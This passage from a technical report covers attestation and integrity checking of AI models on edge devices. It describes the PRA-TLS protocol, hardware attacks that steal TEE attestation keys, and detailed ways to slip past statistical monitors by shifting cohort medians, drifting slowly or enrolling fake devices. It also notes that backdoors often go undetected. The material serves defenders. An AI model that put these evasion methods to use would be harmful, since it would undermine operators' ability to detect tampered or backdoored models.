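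Evidence from the launch of a protected virtual machine does not cover programs and libraries that the machine loads later. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) checks these files before they can run, from a part of the virtual machine more privileged than the operating system. It could protect an edge server with a suitable AMD processor. It checks executable files, so the operator would still have to measure the model's weights separately.

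#### How PRA-TLS attests the calling program

In PRA-TLS, the system by Sasaki and colleagues, a background program measures the ordinary program that calls a protected application in a TEE. One exchange works as follows:

1. The protected application opens an encrypted connection to the verifier and receives a nonce.
2. It sends the nonce to the background program. The message has to pass through the calling program, which may be malicious.
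3. The background program hashes the calling program's code. The TPM signs the start-up registers together with H(nonce || code hash).
4. A second protected application encrypts the nonce with a key that only protected applications from the same developer on the same machine can derive.
5. The first protected application derives this key too and checks the encrypted nonce. If the answer came from another machine, the check fails.
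6. It puts the signed evidence into its certificate for the connection, and the verifier compares the values with its reference values.

Steps 4 and 5 are meant to prevent relays. But the check in step 5 covers the encrypted nonce and not the TPM's signature, so the verifier should also confirm that the signature comes from the TPM it has registered for this machine.

Sasaki and colleagues analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model for possible attacks, and found no way to replay, forge or relay evidence within their model. The proof assumes perfect cryptography and a sound kernel and background program. It also excludes an attacker who moves the TPM to another machine.

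On a server, the median time to open a connection was 1,301 milliseconds, compared with 2.758 milliseconds for an ordinary encrypted connection. The longer time includes attesting the TEE itself, so the test does not show how much of the delay comes from attesting the calling program. Such a delay is acceptable for a connection that stays open for hours, but not for one that the camera opens for every image.

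Even with PRA-TLS, an attacker could hold a photograph of an empty corridor in front of the lens or replace the image sensor. A sensor that signs its images would make replacement harder and the camera more expensive, but it wouldn't prevent the photograph attack because it would sign those images too.

### Root of trust: the protected hardware leaks its key

In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on server processors can be cheap. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack that places a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data travelling between them. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted, and attackers can infer secrets from the patterns. The team built the equipment for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment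 at about $170,000.

Researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers with fully trusted, up-to-date status. With these keys, they could sign evidence for software running without TEE protection. They could also present attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own, so an AI workload could run unprotected while its user received valid evidence of protection. On AMD servers, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

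Another 2025 attack, Battering RAM, used a module that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. The module cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. Intel says an optional integrity mode in some newer processors can provide additional protection against this kind of attack. Neither Intel nor AMD offers a fix for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) maintains that its technology does not cover such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. A software update cannot change the encryption hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware is unrealistic.

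These attacks do not always require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret that AMD's EPYC Milan server processors use to derive their attestation keys.

#### Edge servers and phones

In a data centre, guards and locked rooms make physical attacks difficult. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the technology's security model trusts whoever physically hosts the machine. An edge server in a shop or a customer's basement may have the same processor without the guards. *TEE.fail* applies to edge servers with the affected processors, and the host may be the person the operator is worried about. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the attack time at 15 minutes, so even a short visit could be enough.

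One countermeasure is to verify where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) combines the TEE's evidence with a TPM quote that identifies the machine as part of a cloud provider's data centre. This works well for cloud servers but excludes edge servers by design. An edge operator can instead accept only processors on its own list, so that a key stolen from somebody else's server is useless. It can also lock the cabinets and fit switches that erase the keys when someone opens the case. A legitimate repair that opens the case would also erase the keys, and the operator would have to enrol the server again.

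The results do not carry over directly to phones. The 2025 attacks used servers with removable memory modules, while phone makers usually solder the memory in place, often on top of the processor. Many phones also keep attestation keys in a separate security chip. These differences make the attacks harder to apply to phones, but none of the studies tested one.

*Hello Again* (2026) describes physical attacks that bypass protected counters in laptops' flash chips. Some devices use similar counters to reject old software, so an operator that relies on one to prevent model rollback should check which chip stores it. A counter inside the processor or security chip is usually harder to reach but may cost more.

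There is little sign that criminals use the server attacks. When researchers published TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence of its use outside the laboratory. A burglar can defeat a warehouse camera more easily by covering it. Attacking the hardware makes more sense if one key gives access to something valuable, such as an expensive model or a whole fleet, so no two devices should share a secret.

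### Statistics: the normal range is too wide or has moved

An attacker can also try to look normal. In the earlier cohort, with a median confidence score of 0.91 and a MAD of 0.01, the operator flags robust z-scores beyond 3.5. That allows scores of up to

3.5 × 0.01 ÷ 0.6745 ≈ 0.052

above or below the median. A tampered camera with a score of 0.87 is therefore within the normal range. If malware controls what the camera reports, it can simply send 0.91. The server should calculate its own statistics where possible, for example by running an intact model on a sample of the camera's images, but this uses more bandwidth and exposes more private data.

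#### Moving the median

To make larger changes look normal, the attacker has to move the baseline. Suppose the attacker controls a share a of the cohort and makes all of these cameras report low scores. The cohort's median then falls to the score below which a fraction

q = (0.5 − a) ÷ (1 − a)

of the intact cameras lie. If a is 20%, q is 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 37.5%. If the intact scores follow a normal distribution, the median falls by about a third of a standard deviation. For a cohort of 2,000 cameras, the formula gives:

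| Controlled cameras | Share of the cohort | New median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.909 |
| 200 | 10% | 0.908 |
| 400 | 20% | 0.905 |
| 800 | 40% | 0.896 |
| 1,001 | Just over 50% | Any score the attacker chooses |

The attacker needs about 810 cameras to move the median by one standard deviation (0.015). Repeating the attack every week does not move the median further, as long as the intact cameras keep reporting the same scores. Small cohorts are much easier to control, because 11 cameras are a majority in a cohort of 20.

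The controlled cameras can shift the median without reporting extreme scores. If 400 of them report 0.86, which is inside the original range, the median moves as far as it would if they reported 0.60. The MAD also rises, from 0.010 to about 0.014. As a result, the z-score of a camera that scored 0.84 changes from −4.7 to about −3, and the camera passes. A histogram would reveal this attack, since 400 cameras with nearly the same low score form a second peak.

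#### Slow changes

Baselines that follow a device's own history are easier to shift. Suppose the operator compares each camera's weekly score with its average over the previous four weeks. If an attacker lowers the score by 0.005 a week, the difference never exceeds 0.0125. After 20 weeks the score has fallen by 0.10 without an alarm.

Measured against a fixed reference from the first week, the total change exceeds 0.052 in week 11. The operator has to renew the reference after every legitimate change to the model, and should check the new version independently first.

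If a rate limit lets the baseline move by at most 0.002 a week without a person's approval, the same attack triggers an alarm in week 18. An attacker who lowers the score by only 0.002 a week avoids the alarm, but needs 50 weeks to lower it by 0.10. Someone must also review any legitimate changes that exceed the limit.

#### False devices

An attacker might enrol devices that do not exist instead of taking over real cameras. If enrolment requires only a serial number, one computer can imitate thousands of cameras. In a cohort with 2,000 intact cameras, the attacker needs 500 false ones to make up 20% of the total and 2,001 to make up a majority.

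Hardware-backed enrolment makes it much more expensive to enrol false devices. If every device must prove that it has its own certified attestation key, and the operator accepts each key only once, an attacker needs 500 real chips to enrol 500 false devices. At $50 per camera, that costs $25,000. The protection fails if many devices share a key, because the operator cannot tell how many devices are using it.

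The operator can go further in its own warehouses and accept only the cameras it bought. An app developer cannot do this, but it can limit how fast a cohort grows. At 20 new devices a week, enrolling 500 devices would take 25 weeks. The limit would also delay legitimate new users, so it is better to let new devices use the app immediately but leave their data out of the baseline at first.

### The three adversaries and the checks

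The table covers the worst case described earlier, in which remote malware controls the kernel. "Stopped" means the attacker cannot make the change and still pass the check. "Costlier" means the attacker can pass but needs extra resources, such as an unaltered device, an intact copy of the model or a stolen key.

| Check | Remote malware | Owner with full software control | Attacker with physical access |
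|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up measurements | Stopped if the change survives a restart, otherwise missed | Costlier: relay to an unaltered device | Costlier: stolen key or altered hardware |
| Hash of the model file at loading | Stopped if the kernel is still sound at loading, otherwise missed | Costlier: relay to an unaltered device | Costlier: malicious storage or stolen key |
| Hash of weights in memory, ordinary software | Missed | Missed | Stopped for bit flips, missed if the software is altered too |
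| Hash of weights in memory, from a TEE | Stopped for lasting changes, missed between checks | Costlier: relay to an unaltered device | Costlier: stolen key |
| Hardware record of changes (RATA) | Stopped for program memory, missed for data memory | Stopped for program memory, missed for data memory | Costlier: altered hardware |
| Watermark (AttestLLM) | Missed | Missed | Stopped for a replaced model, missed for small changes |
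| Fresh test inputs | Costlier: intact copy of the model; inactive backdoors often missed | Costlier: intact copy of the model; inactive backdoors often missed | Costlier: intact copy of the model; inactive backdoors often missed |
| Evidence bound to the device and connection | Stopped for relays | Stopped for relays | Costlier: stolen key |
| Cohort comparison | Costlier for large changes, missed for small ones | Costlier for large changes, missed for small ones | Costlier for large changes, missed for small ones |
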